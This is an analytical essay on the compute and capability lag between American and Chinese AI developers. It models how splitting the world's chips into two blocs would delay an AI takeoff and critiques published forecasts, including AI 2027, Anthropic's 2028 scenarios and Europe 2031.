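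Stolen algorithms are less complete than stolen weights. Blueprints for chipmaking machines are of limited use without technicians who know how to operate them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, asked whether the same is true of algorithms. Heim thought this tacit knowledge might matter less in AI because the field is young. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that American and Chinese companies all take algorithmic secrets from one another. Many researchers would quit if a crackdown forced them to work on a secure military base without phones. Successful thefts may never become public, so the known cases can't establish how often theft happens.

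### The measured lag

If software passes freely, the follower's lag depends only on compute:

lag in years = log₁₀(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ frontier speed

If both blocs concentrate their compute equally, a follower with one-fifteenth of the leader's compute should be 1.2 years behind when the frontier advances by 1 OOM a year. At the central ratio of 9 to 1 for the end of 2025, the lag is 11 months. A speed of 1 OOM a year is reasonable for recent years, since a yearly tripling of software efficiency adds 0.48 OOM and growth in training compute supplies the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years.

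Most measurements of the lag count the time since an American or closed model first matched the score of the best Chinese or open one. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) runs its own tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) counts the days between releases, and *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from the newsletter Interconnects, gives a judgement based on Kimi K3's release materials.

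| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US frontiers, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months | Interconnects |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

Epoch AI's latest estimate of the American lead over China is seven months, based on data ending in December 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives a newer figure for open models. That figure is a fair substitute because the leading open models are Chinese, but it leaves out any closed Chinese model that is better. The same paper reports an average gap of 8 ECI points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that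 rate 8 points take seven months. The American lead in mid-2026 was therefore four months if measured directly in time, or seven if converted from the gap in scores.

Some estimates are much lower. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that Kimi K3 had reduced the AI gap with the US to a couple of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nearly every published estimate is below the 11 to 14 months that compute alone implies.

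### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap

Benchmark choice accounts for part of the difference. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, compared with about eight months in CAISI's evaluation, which used a set of benchmarks fixed in advance. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On the resulting ability scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

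DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on well-known mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private software test, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hacking challenges, they scored 32% and 71%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and a test can't show much of a gap when every leading model scores above 95%.

Kimi K3's test results disagreed in a similar way. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But it performed well below the newest frontier models in government tests of hacking ability, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In late October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis added harder engineering and research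 tasks and more private test questions to its index. Qi reports that Moonshot's best model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. On the new one, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Benchmarks also miss the part of the lag that comes from unreleased models. They usually cover a model only from its release, whereas a takeoff model counts a training run when it finishes. The forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compares release dates and puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 less than two months behind Claude Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally in February 2026, while Moonshot probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Allowing for this adds about four months, which raises the estimate to about six. Adding the same four months to CAISI's eight would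 give a year, close to the 11 months that a nine-to-one compute ratio implies. The four months is a guess from a single case, though, and the delay surely varies.

The lag could shorten if China concentrated its compute in fewer laboratories than the US-aligned bloc does, because individual laboratories train the models. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has 5% to 10% of the world's compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. At growth of one order of magnitude a year, that five- to tenfold ratio implies a lag of 8 to 12 months. If China pooled its chips, as the group's scenario assumes, the leading American company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, and the lag would fall to two to four months. Pooling can't explain the lags measured so far, however.

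Comparing actual training runs avoids the question of concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and, more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25. The ratio is about 16 to 1, so with shared software the Chinese model should have been 14 months behind. Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025 with a score that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, almost seven months earlier. That required getting roughly four times as much from each operation as shared software would allow, which is about the saving that Epoch AI attributes to distillation.

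Comparing other pairs of models gives very different results. Grok 4 was trained with about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which would imply a lag of two years, but it scored only about two points higher. Training compute evidently predicts individual models' scores poorly, so the fourfold figure could easily be a coincidence.

These comparisons leave little room for a large Chinese deficit in software. Such a deficit would add to the lag caused by China's smaller supply of compute, and the measured lag is already shorter than compute alone would produce. American advances therefore probably reach Chinese developers within months, through some mixture of reading, copying and rediscovery. The lag cannot similarly be used to estimate the flow from China to the United States, which is the flow that affects frontier speed, because Chinese ideas that speed up American developers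 can also help Chinese ones and could leave the lag unchanged.

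## A worked comparison of one-world and two-bloc forecasts

Splitting the world's chips and research between two blocs reduces the leading bloc's effective compute. Dividing that reduction by the frontier speed gives a delay in years, and readers can check the calculations below with a calculator. The inputs come from published models, but the two-bloc results are derived here and don't appear in any of those models.

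### The basic case

The starting point is Davidson's takeoff without automation. A rising run fraction supplies one of the 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) that it has to cross, and the other 3 come at about 0.4 OOM a year:

one-world takeoff = 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years

Davidson rounds this to eight. Now suppose that on the day takeoff begins, the world splits into two blocs that exchange nothing and whose shares never change. The leading bloc has a share s of both chips and research. It loses log₁₀(1/s) from its largest training run and r times as much from its software, where r, the returns to research, is 1.25. Therefore

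delay = (1 + r) × log₁₀(1/s) ÷ frontier speed

| Leading bloc's share, s | Training loss, OOMs | Long-run software loss, OOMs | Total loss, OOMs | Largest delay, years | Takeoff, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.103 | 0.26 | 7.8 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.281 | 0.70 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0.301 | 0.376 | 0.677 | 1.69 | 9.2 |

If compute is split 90 to 10 between the two blocs, roughly as it is now, takeoff lasts three months longer than in the one-world forecast. An equal split would add about 20 months.

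These are upper limits, because they charge the whole software loss from the first day, and in practice it builds up slowly. If research input grows at a rate g, then t years after the split

leader's software ÷ one-world software = [w + (1 − w) × s^λ]^(1/φ), where w = e^(−λ × g × t)

With λ at 0.4, φ at 0.32 and g at 25% a year, the three delays fall to 0.19, 0.52 and 1.27 years if we count only the losses that arrive before takeoff ends. These delays are about a quarter shorter than those in the table.

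The formula for the delay doesn't include the distance. Davidson thinks the full gap could be anywhere from 1 to 8 OOMs. By this method, a gap of 2 OOMs takes two and a half years to cross and a gap of 8 takes more than seventeen, but the split adds at most three months to either when the leader has 90% of the compute. The delay from a split therefore depends little on the requirements for full automation or the size of the gap, the two inputs that Davidson ranks as mattering most for the length of takeoff.

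### Shared research and faster progress

Two changes make the example more realistic. First, half of the follower's research now reaches the leader, so the leader's effective share of research is s + 0.5(1 − s), or 95%, 87.5% and 75% in the three cases. Second, a higher frontier speed of 1 OOM a year shortens the one-world takeoff to three years.

| Frontier speed | Spillover | Delay at 90%, years | Delay at 75%, years | Delay at 50%, years |
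|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 OOM a year | None | 0.26 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| 0.4 OOM a year | Half | 0.18 | 0.49 | 1.14 |
| 1 OOM a year | None | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 1 OOM a year | Half | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Spillover can't remove the loss of training compute. Even if a leading bloc with 75% of the chips received all of the follower's research, it would still be 0.125 OOM short, a delay of 0.31 years at the slower speed and 0.12 years at the faster one.

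Even 1 OOM a year may be too slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that software alone now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the frontier speed would be 1.7 OOMs a year, with a range from 1.0 to 2.4. At 1.7, a one-world takeoff lasts less than two years, and a complete split at 75% adds two months. The guess is loose, since the published estimates behind it have error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and none fully captures gains from post-training.

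### Starting from the run that developers actually trained

Both tables compare the leading bloc with an undivided world that could have trained a larger model from the start. The largest training run on record already reflects the division of chips, so a forecast that starts from it should subtract only the software loss. At 0.4 OOM a year without spillover, the delays become 0.14, 0.39 and 0.94 years. At 1 OOM a year with half spillover, they are 0.03, 0.07 and 0.16 years, so the split delays a bloc with a 90% share by ten days.

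Part of the software loss may be in the data as well. If the leader has been receiving half of the follower's research all along, the observed pace of software progress reflects that, and continuing in the same way adds no further delay. What would matter is a change. If the half that now crosses the border stopped crossing it, the long-run loss would be

r × log₁₀[(s + 0.5(1 − s)) ÷ s]

which is 0.029 OOM at a 90% share, 0.084 at 75% and 0.220 at 50%. At 0.4 OOM a year, those losses cost about four weeks, eleven weeks and six and a half months.

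The training loss returns once the run fraction reaches its ceiling. How soon that happens depends on how much compute leading developers can still take from other uses. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own about a third of the world's AI compute, and it isn't clear that their frontier labs use even half of that. Both labs could therefore expand a good deal before the split between blocs limited them.

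### One case with unequal growth

So far the shares have stayed constant. Suppose instead that the leader starts with 75% of the chips, that both blocs have the same software, and that the leader's largest run grows by 0.4 OOM a year while the follower's grows by 0.5. (The rates are invented.) With equal run fractions, the follower starts log₁₀(3), or 0.48 OOM, behind. It takes the lead after 4.8 years and completes takeoff after

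(3 + 0.48) ÷ 0.5 = 6.95 years

A one-world forecast from the same starting run uses the growth of the combined total, and finishes when

0.75 × 10^(0.4t) + 0.25 × 10^(0.5t) = 1,000

which gives t = 6.78 years. The one-world forecast is therefore two months too early. Somebody who assumed that the first leader would stay ahead would forecast 7.5 years and be more than six months too late. When the smaller bloc is catching up, the world total can be the better guide of the two.

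The evidence suggests that the two blocs' compute stocks will diverge, at least for the next few years. Huawei will probably fall further behind Nvidia if it can't get foreign memory. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which limits what they can spend on chips without help from the state or other businesses. If the two stocks keep growing at the central rates for 2026, the leader's share rises from 90% to 96% in three years, and the training compute it loses to the split shrinks from 0.046 to 0.019 OOM. At 1 OOM of growth a year, that reduction saves the leader about ten days.

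### One case in which AI does the research

When AI systems do the research, a bloc with fewer chips also has fewer researchers, so the split stretches the whole takeoff instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Davidson and Houlden simulate progress after a company has replaced each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, with the number of chips held constant. In 57% of their simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happens within one year. They put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, so three years' worth is the same 3 OOMs as before, and one year is a convenient baseline for how long they take.

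Their law raises total research input to the power λ, where λ has a median of 0.6. A bloc with a share s of the chips can run s times as many AI researchers and experiments as the whole world could, so it needs s^(−0.6) times as long to reach any given level of software. A takeoff that would last one year with all the chips lasts 1.07 years with 90% of them (24 days longer), 1.19 years with 75% (ten weeks longer) and 1.52 years with 50% (six months longer). These figures assume that no research passes between the blocs.

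The delays are shorter than those at 1 OOM a year, but they are a larger fraction of the takeoff. For a bloc with 75% of world compute, the split adds 19% to the one-year takeoff and 9% to the three-year one. The result also depends on which inputs the penalty for parallel work applies to. In one of their estimates of the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden apply it only to researchers. The exponent on s then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and a bloc with 75% takes 26% longer.

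A slower baseline lengthens the delay proportionally. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate of 1.5 years from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lengthening that period by 19% would add three and a half months, and lengthening it by 7% would add five weeks. Both delays are probably too high, because chips would continue to accumulate during those 18 months.

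### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time from a reference case. In the reference case, the leader has 90% of chips and research, half of the follower's research reaches the leader, r is 1.25, and the frontier advances 1 OOM a year. These assumptions give a delay of 27 days. The rows are ordered by how much the delay changes.

| Assumption | Values tried | Delay, days |
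|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of chips and research | 95% to 76% | 13 to 69 |
| Frontier speed, OOMs a year | 1.7 to 0.4 | 16 to 67 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.44 to 5.5 | 20 to 61 |
| Leader's share of research alone | 90% to 59% | 27 to 62 |
| Spillover to the leader | All to none | 17 to 38 |
| Starting point | Observed run, or undivided world | 10 or 27 |

The share comes first even though its range covers only the low-China to high-China estimates. The 95% corresponds to Epoch AI's count of chips by owner. Two equal blocs would raise the delay to 167 days, far longer than in any other row. The 59% in the fourth row is an extreme case based on China's 41% share of top AI papers.

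The returns to research probably belong near the bottom for a takeoff this short. With r at 5.5, the long-run software loss is 0.12 OOM, but with λ at 0.4 less than 0.03 OOM of it would arrive in three years, and the delay would be 26 days instead of 61. The value of r is very uncertain all the same. Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition, raised it to 4 after two adjustments and brought it down to 1.2 after three more. (They measure software by the number of parallel AI researchers that would be equally useful, so their 1.2 isn't interchangeable with the 1.25 used here.)

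The speed of software progress is also connected to r, the returns to research. If software improves faster than modelers assumed while research input grows as they expected, each unit of research must be producing more, so r must be higher. Epoch AI points out that estimates of r would rise several-fold if the pace were tenfold a year instead of threefold. With a speed of 1.7 OOMs a year and an r of 5.5, the long-run delay is 36 days, longer than in the reference case. Faster progress therefore reliably shortens the delay only if it comes from more chips or more research, not from better returns.

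### What the calculation leaves out

The largest technical omission is research on chips. *GATE* uses Davidson's estimate that each doubling of research effort yields about 5.2 doublings of hardware efficiency, four times as many as for software. If the leading bloc lost access to 5% of the world's hardware research (an invented figure), its chips would eventually be 0.12 OOM less efficient, a bigger loss than the total for a 90% share in the first table. But this loss would take decades to appear. With *GATE*'s φ of 0.077 for hardware and λ at 0.4, it would be less than 0.02 OOM after 7.5 years.

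The formula also treats the training loss and the software loss as separate, although some algorithms work better in larger runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM (an older type of network) at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The transformer's advantage grew by about 0.4 OOM for each extra OOM of compute. If all software progress behaved like this, a leader that lost a quarter of its training compute would lose a further 0.05 OOM of efficiency. That almost certainly overstates the loss, because the experiment used tiny runs and covered one unusually important design change.

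In the other direction, the calculation leaves out any response to the split. A leader would need to put 18% more compute into its largest run to cancel the 27-day delay in the reference case, and 1.9 times as much compute to cancel the effect of a complete split at a 75% share. Rivalry between the blocs might produce increases of that size, or taxes and regulation might take away the money needed for them.

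Some omissions affect one-world and two-bloc forecasts alike. Davidson expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than the simulations suggest, because putting AI systems to work, moving people into new jobs and gathering training data all take time. In the basic case, that adds more than two years, which is longer than the delay from even an equal split. This extra time cancels out of the comparison only if both blocs face the same lags. Davidson also makes no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, such as holding back a system for more than six months. If the leader paused for that long, the pause would exceed every delay given above for a bloc with 90% of the chips, and it would give the follower time to catch up.

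## Published forecasts that separate the United States and China

Nobody appears to have published a run of GATE or the Full Takeoff Model with two blocs, but several forecasts count American and Chinese chips separately. None was designed to measure how a split would change the speed of takeoff. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, using chip estimates from Dean's compute forecast. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two ways that competition with China could turn out. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) estimates each region's share of AI data centers as background to a scenario about Europe's future. An earlier draft of that forecast also reports newer estimates by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

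| Forecast | China's share of compute | World growth | What sets the frontier's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | 13% to 14% of chips in use, 2024 to 2027 | 2.25 times a year | The leading company's own chips |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 estimates | 11% in 2026, about 16% by 2030, in power | To 300 gigawatts by 2030 | The leading company, in a separate model |
| Anthropic | About 8% of the two countries' total, if controls tighten | Not given | Compute, by argument without equations |
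| Europe 2031 | 11% now, 15% by 2031, in power | 2.2 times a year, slowing to 1.25 | Not modelled |

### One company's share of the world total

Dean calculates the size of the largest training run from the chips available while it lasts:

largest run = world compute × leading company's share × fraction of its chips used for training

World compute grows because chipmakers produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year and each unit of area performs 1.35 times as much computation. Dean expects high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins the memory to the processor) to limit production until the end of 2027. After that, a shortage of silicon wafers would slow the growth in chip area to about 1.25 times a year.

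This formula doesn't include China's share. Dean gives the leading company 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027, or 20% of a world total of 100 million. Excluding China's 13 million would raise the company's share to 23% of 87 million, but its training run would be the same size, because the world total is only a starting point for estimating the company's chips. Dean also keeps China's share roughly constant, so American and Chinese compute grow at about the same rate, and the forecast can't be used to tell which of them the frontier follows.

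In this forecast, only the leading company's compute feeds back into progress. In the last quarter of 2027, the company uses 6% of its chips to run AI researchers and 35% for experiments. Dean estimates that AI speeds up the company's research 2,000-fold by then, compared with fourfold at the start of the year. He labels that quarter "racing", and the share of chips serving customers falls from 18% to 13%. A rival could therefore speed up progress at the frontier by changing how the leader uses its chips, even if the rival's own chips contribute nothing.

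Dean's chip estimates have been more accurate than the training-run forecasts derived from them. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute in 2024 at 386,000 H100 equivalents, and Dean's figure for the end of that year was 460,000. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, close to Dean's 10 gigawatts. Dean expected the world to have 40 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, and current growth would give about 53 million. But Dean expected a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP to finish by February 2026, which is eight times the largest run on record.

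The AI Futures Project's later model also follows a leading company instead of a country. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. They estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, then extrapolate until uplift reaches the Automated Coder's level. For example, if uplift were 1.5 today and uplift minus 1 doubled every six months, uplift would be 3 in a year and 5 in eighteen months.

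Such a trend already reflects the world's current division, because it comes from companies that can read Chinese papers but can't use China's chips. A two-bloc version would need a different trend only if that division changed.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the Project's newest scenario, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. Instead, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. In two-bloc terms, spillover rises to nearly 1, and the agreement, rather than either country's chips, sets the speed of the frontier. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that the scenario is what they think should happen, not what they expect.

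### Why China stays close in AI 2027

In AI 2027, national compute mainly determines how far behind China is. China lags by 3 to 6 months through 2028, although the United States has five times as many chips. The AI Futures Project explains in a follow-up essay that China pools most of its chips in one national effort while American companies stay separate.

Dean's figures for this pooling don't quite agree with each other. In one passage, Chinese developers start with about 3% of world compute devoted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. In another they start with 2%. Both passages concern the end of 2024, and by the end of 2027 the figure is 12%. Starting from 2%, the Chinese effort's compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, faster than OpenAI's 3.6-fold, and the gap narrows. Starting from 3%, both grow 3.6-fold and the gap stays the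 same. (These growth rates are derived from Dean's shares and world totals.)

The Project also considers whether talent could make up for China's shortage of chips. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that China might eventually have 2 to 4 times America's research talent, but concludes that this would hardly matter. In its model of takeoff, a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck.

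That reply is weaker than it looks. If progress is proportional to a constant power of the number of researchers, the Project's figures imply an exponent of about 0.47, so four times the talent would make progress 1.9 times as fast. The true exponent should be somewhat lower, since the researchers added in the thousandfold increase are also exceptionally good. But if the bottleneck tightens gradually, the first few doublings would speed up progress by more than a constant exponent implies. The essay's better argument is that algorithms leak, so neither country could keep a large advantage in them. But then some of the benefit of extra Chinese researchers would reach American companies and speed up the frontier.

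After 2027, the Project expects the outcome to depend on chip controls. It expects the American lead to shrink to nearly nothing by 2030 if enforcement stays weak, but to last until 2035 or later if enforcement is strong. The Project's newer estimates still put the United States at 84% of the world's AI data center power in 2030 and China at about 16%, so China would have to pool its chips for the lead to vanish. If China used all of its 16% in one project and the leading American company had 20% of the world total, the lag from compute would be five weeks at a frontier speed of 1 OOM a year. The lag would be about six months if Chinese chips still needed 2.5 times as much power for the same computation, as the Europe 2031 figures imply they do now.

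The Project is a nonprofit that accepts donations and doesn't sell AI, but it campaigns. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. The essay says the group worries most about AI systems with the wrong goals and would prefer an international agreement to a race. It recommends chip controls to readers who care more about beating China.

### The missing Chinese factories

A forum post about a Huawei paper, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, complains that Dean "basically completely ignores China" when forecasting chip production. CloudMatrix 384 is a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend chips closely enough to work on one large model. A commenter in the same discussion argues that such systems could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years, if cost doesn't matter and everything works.

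The complaint is partly right, because Dean forecasts production from the capacity of Taiwan's TSMC and the big South Korean and American memory makers, with no similar calculation for Chinese factories. Dean considers Chinese chips only when dividing up the world total. That step assumes that China will make large quantities of chips about three years behind Nvidia's in quality, that smuggling will continue, and that the share owned by China's four largest technology companies will fall from 9% to 8%.

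The Project responds that CloudMatrix needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's equivalent, and that it used Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory. The Project also estimates that export controls make compute 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. It concludes that the gap will stay the same size. However, its price and spending figures together imply that American companies were buying 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, so a gap of 5 to 1 would slowly widen.

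The evidence since then also points to a widening gap, and China's stock is probably growing more slowly than the world's. A detailed model of Chinese factories would therefore probably have lowered Dean's forecast of China's share. The lack of such a model matters more for the 2030s, when the Project itself expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips and benefit from its abundant electricity.

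### Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic says that American AI may be able to be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 if the United States and its allies act now, but it does not predict that this will happen. In its first scenario, the US government stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centers to Chinese developers and disrupts distillation. China then has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American companies release in 2028. In the second scenario, the government leaves these routes open or loosens controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

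Neither scenario comes with equations or growth rates. The closest thing to an input is Anthropic's estimate, taken from another study, that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened controls. If the frontier advances 1 OOM a year and both blocs share software, that ratio gives a lag of just over 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would need a hundredfold gap in effective compute, so American software would also have to be nine times as efficient as China's. With a 90% share of research and returns of 1.25, the leader could build up that software advantage only if less than a tenth of its research reached China, and even then it would take many years.

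Anthropic also expects progress to accelerate, which makes a long lead harder to reach. At 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, an 11-to-1 advantage gives a lead of only seven months, and a 24-month lead would require a ratio of about 2,500 to 1.

The compute gap could grow without any help from policy, however. At the central growth rates for 2026, the ratio between the blocs would reach about 24 to 1 by the end of 2028, which implies a lag of 17 months at 1 OOM a year. Measured lags have recently been about two-thirds to three-quarters as long as compute alone implies. If that continued, China would be about a year behind. A lead near the bottom of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible on present trends, while two years looks very unlikely. (These lags are derived here and are not Anthropic's.)

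Policy has also moved towards the first scenario since Anthropic wrote in May 2026. By then, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote access to American chips, but the Senate had not passed the bill. The Commerce Department's November rule now requires licences for much of that access.

Anthropic is more explicit than the other forecasters about how a country's compute affects its research. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic concludes that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". Davidson and Houlden model the same loop, but Anthropic doesn't provide exponents like theirs, so readers can't calculate how quickly the advantage compounds. Some observers reply that scarcity will push Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic answers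 that better algorithms multiply compute but can't replace it. However, Magic's low-cost pretraining suggests that better algorithms can replace quite a lot of compute, at least for a developer that is catching up.

A longer American lead can also come entirely from slowing China down, without faster progress at the frontier. Anthropic suggests that a comfortable lead might even slow the frontier, because it argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models sooner and with fewer precautions.

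Anthropic has a direct interest in the policies it asks for, since Chinese models compete with its own. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its competitors, and support for exports of American AI would enlarge its market. Anthropic presents the policies as a way to keep authoritarian governments from leading in AI and to leave room for safety work. It may well be sincere, but its estimates of what the policies would achieve need independent support.

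### A forecast in which only the shares move

The Europe 2031 forecast starts with about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the beginning of 2026 and reaches about 370 in 2031. Its main constraint is the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. About 700 of them should exist by 2031, enough in theory to make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards. If half their capacity went to AI, they would make 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast requires.

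China's share rises from 11% to 15%, so its data center power grows about 17-fold while everyone else's grows about 12-fold. But a model that treats the world as one bloc would overstate the larger bloc's growth by just 0.02 OOM over the whole period, or about a week of progress at 1 OOM a year. The slowdown in world growth has a much larger effect, since growth of 2.2 times a year adds 0.34 OOM annually and growth of 1.25 times a year adds only 0.10, before any improvement in computation per watt.

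China's share today is only about 5% in H100 equivalents, according to the same forecast. If Chinese chips remained as energy-inefficient relative to others as they are today, 15% of the power in 2031 would correspond to about 7% of the compute.

An alternative version gives Europe 15% of world compute in 2031 instead of 5%. The world total stays the same, on the assumption that chip factories are already working at close to full capacity, wherever their chips go. The United States loses about 9 percentage points and China about 1.5. If Europe belongs to the US-aligned bloc, that bloc's share rises from 85% to 86.5%, which is worth about three days of progress. But if American developers couldn't use Europe's chips, their national stock would fall from 69% of the world total to 60%, and they would lose about three weeks. Which countries share chips can therefore matter more than how many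 chips China has. (The Europe 2031 forecast does not convert shares into progress, so these delays are derived.)

The forecast supports a scenario that favours a much more ambitious European compute policy. It includes announced projects that may never open, which could inflate Europe's share. Such an error would mostly shift compute between Europe and the United States, with little effect on China's share.

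### Whether China is in the same race

Several critics doubt that China has the goals these forecasts assume. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026) described their goal as using AI to improve many industries and services. *China is running multiple AI races*, also from Brookings, attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both industry constraints and government policy. Even Astral Codex Ten, the blog of AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, describes applications as the area where China is most likely to dominate.

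This objection applies most strongly to Dean's assumption that China will devote 90% of its compute to AGI by the end of 2027. If the share were 40%, Dean's starting figure, the Chinese effort would have 5% of world compute instead of 12%. At a growth rate of one order of magnitude a year, it would be about seven months behind an American company with 20%, instead of three. The American training run would be the same size in both cases.

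The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins, and argues that this belief underlies much of American policy. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, but replies that Beijing and Washington both describe AI as a strategic contest, and that wide adoption of slightly weaker models could itself give China an advantage. Neither argument establishes how China will divide its chips.

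### Economic models

Economists have mostly modelled AI's effects on an economy without considering which country's chips produce the AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from assumed paths of AI capabilities and calculates output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and economic growth reaches 15% a year. Because the path of capabilities is an input, the model could represent a US-China split only through a different path worked out elsewhere.

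Other work deals with where AI systems run and who buys them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) combines the economics of building data centers with a strategy for democracies to stay ahead. BestHub's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* summarises OpenAI's published scenarios for global competition. In one, the United States keeps expanding its compute, but China catches up on cost, customisation and scale of deployment and becomes many countries' preferred supplier. OpenAI, which competes for the same customers, treats Chinese compute as deciding market share, and the scenario has no equation linking that compute to the speed of research.

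Davidson's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world comes closest to a two-country model with feedback. However, it starts when AI can already do all kinds of work, so it does not address how fast the frontier moves before then.
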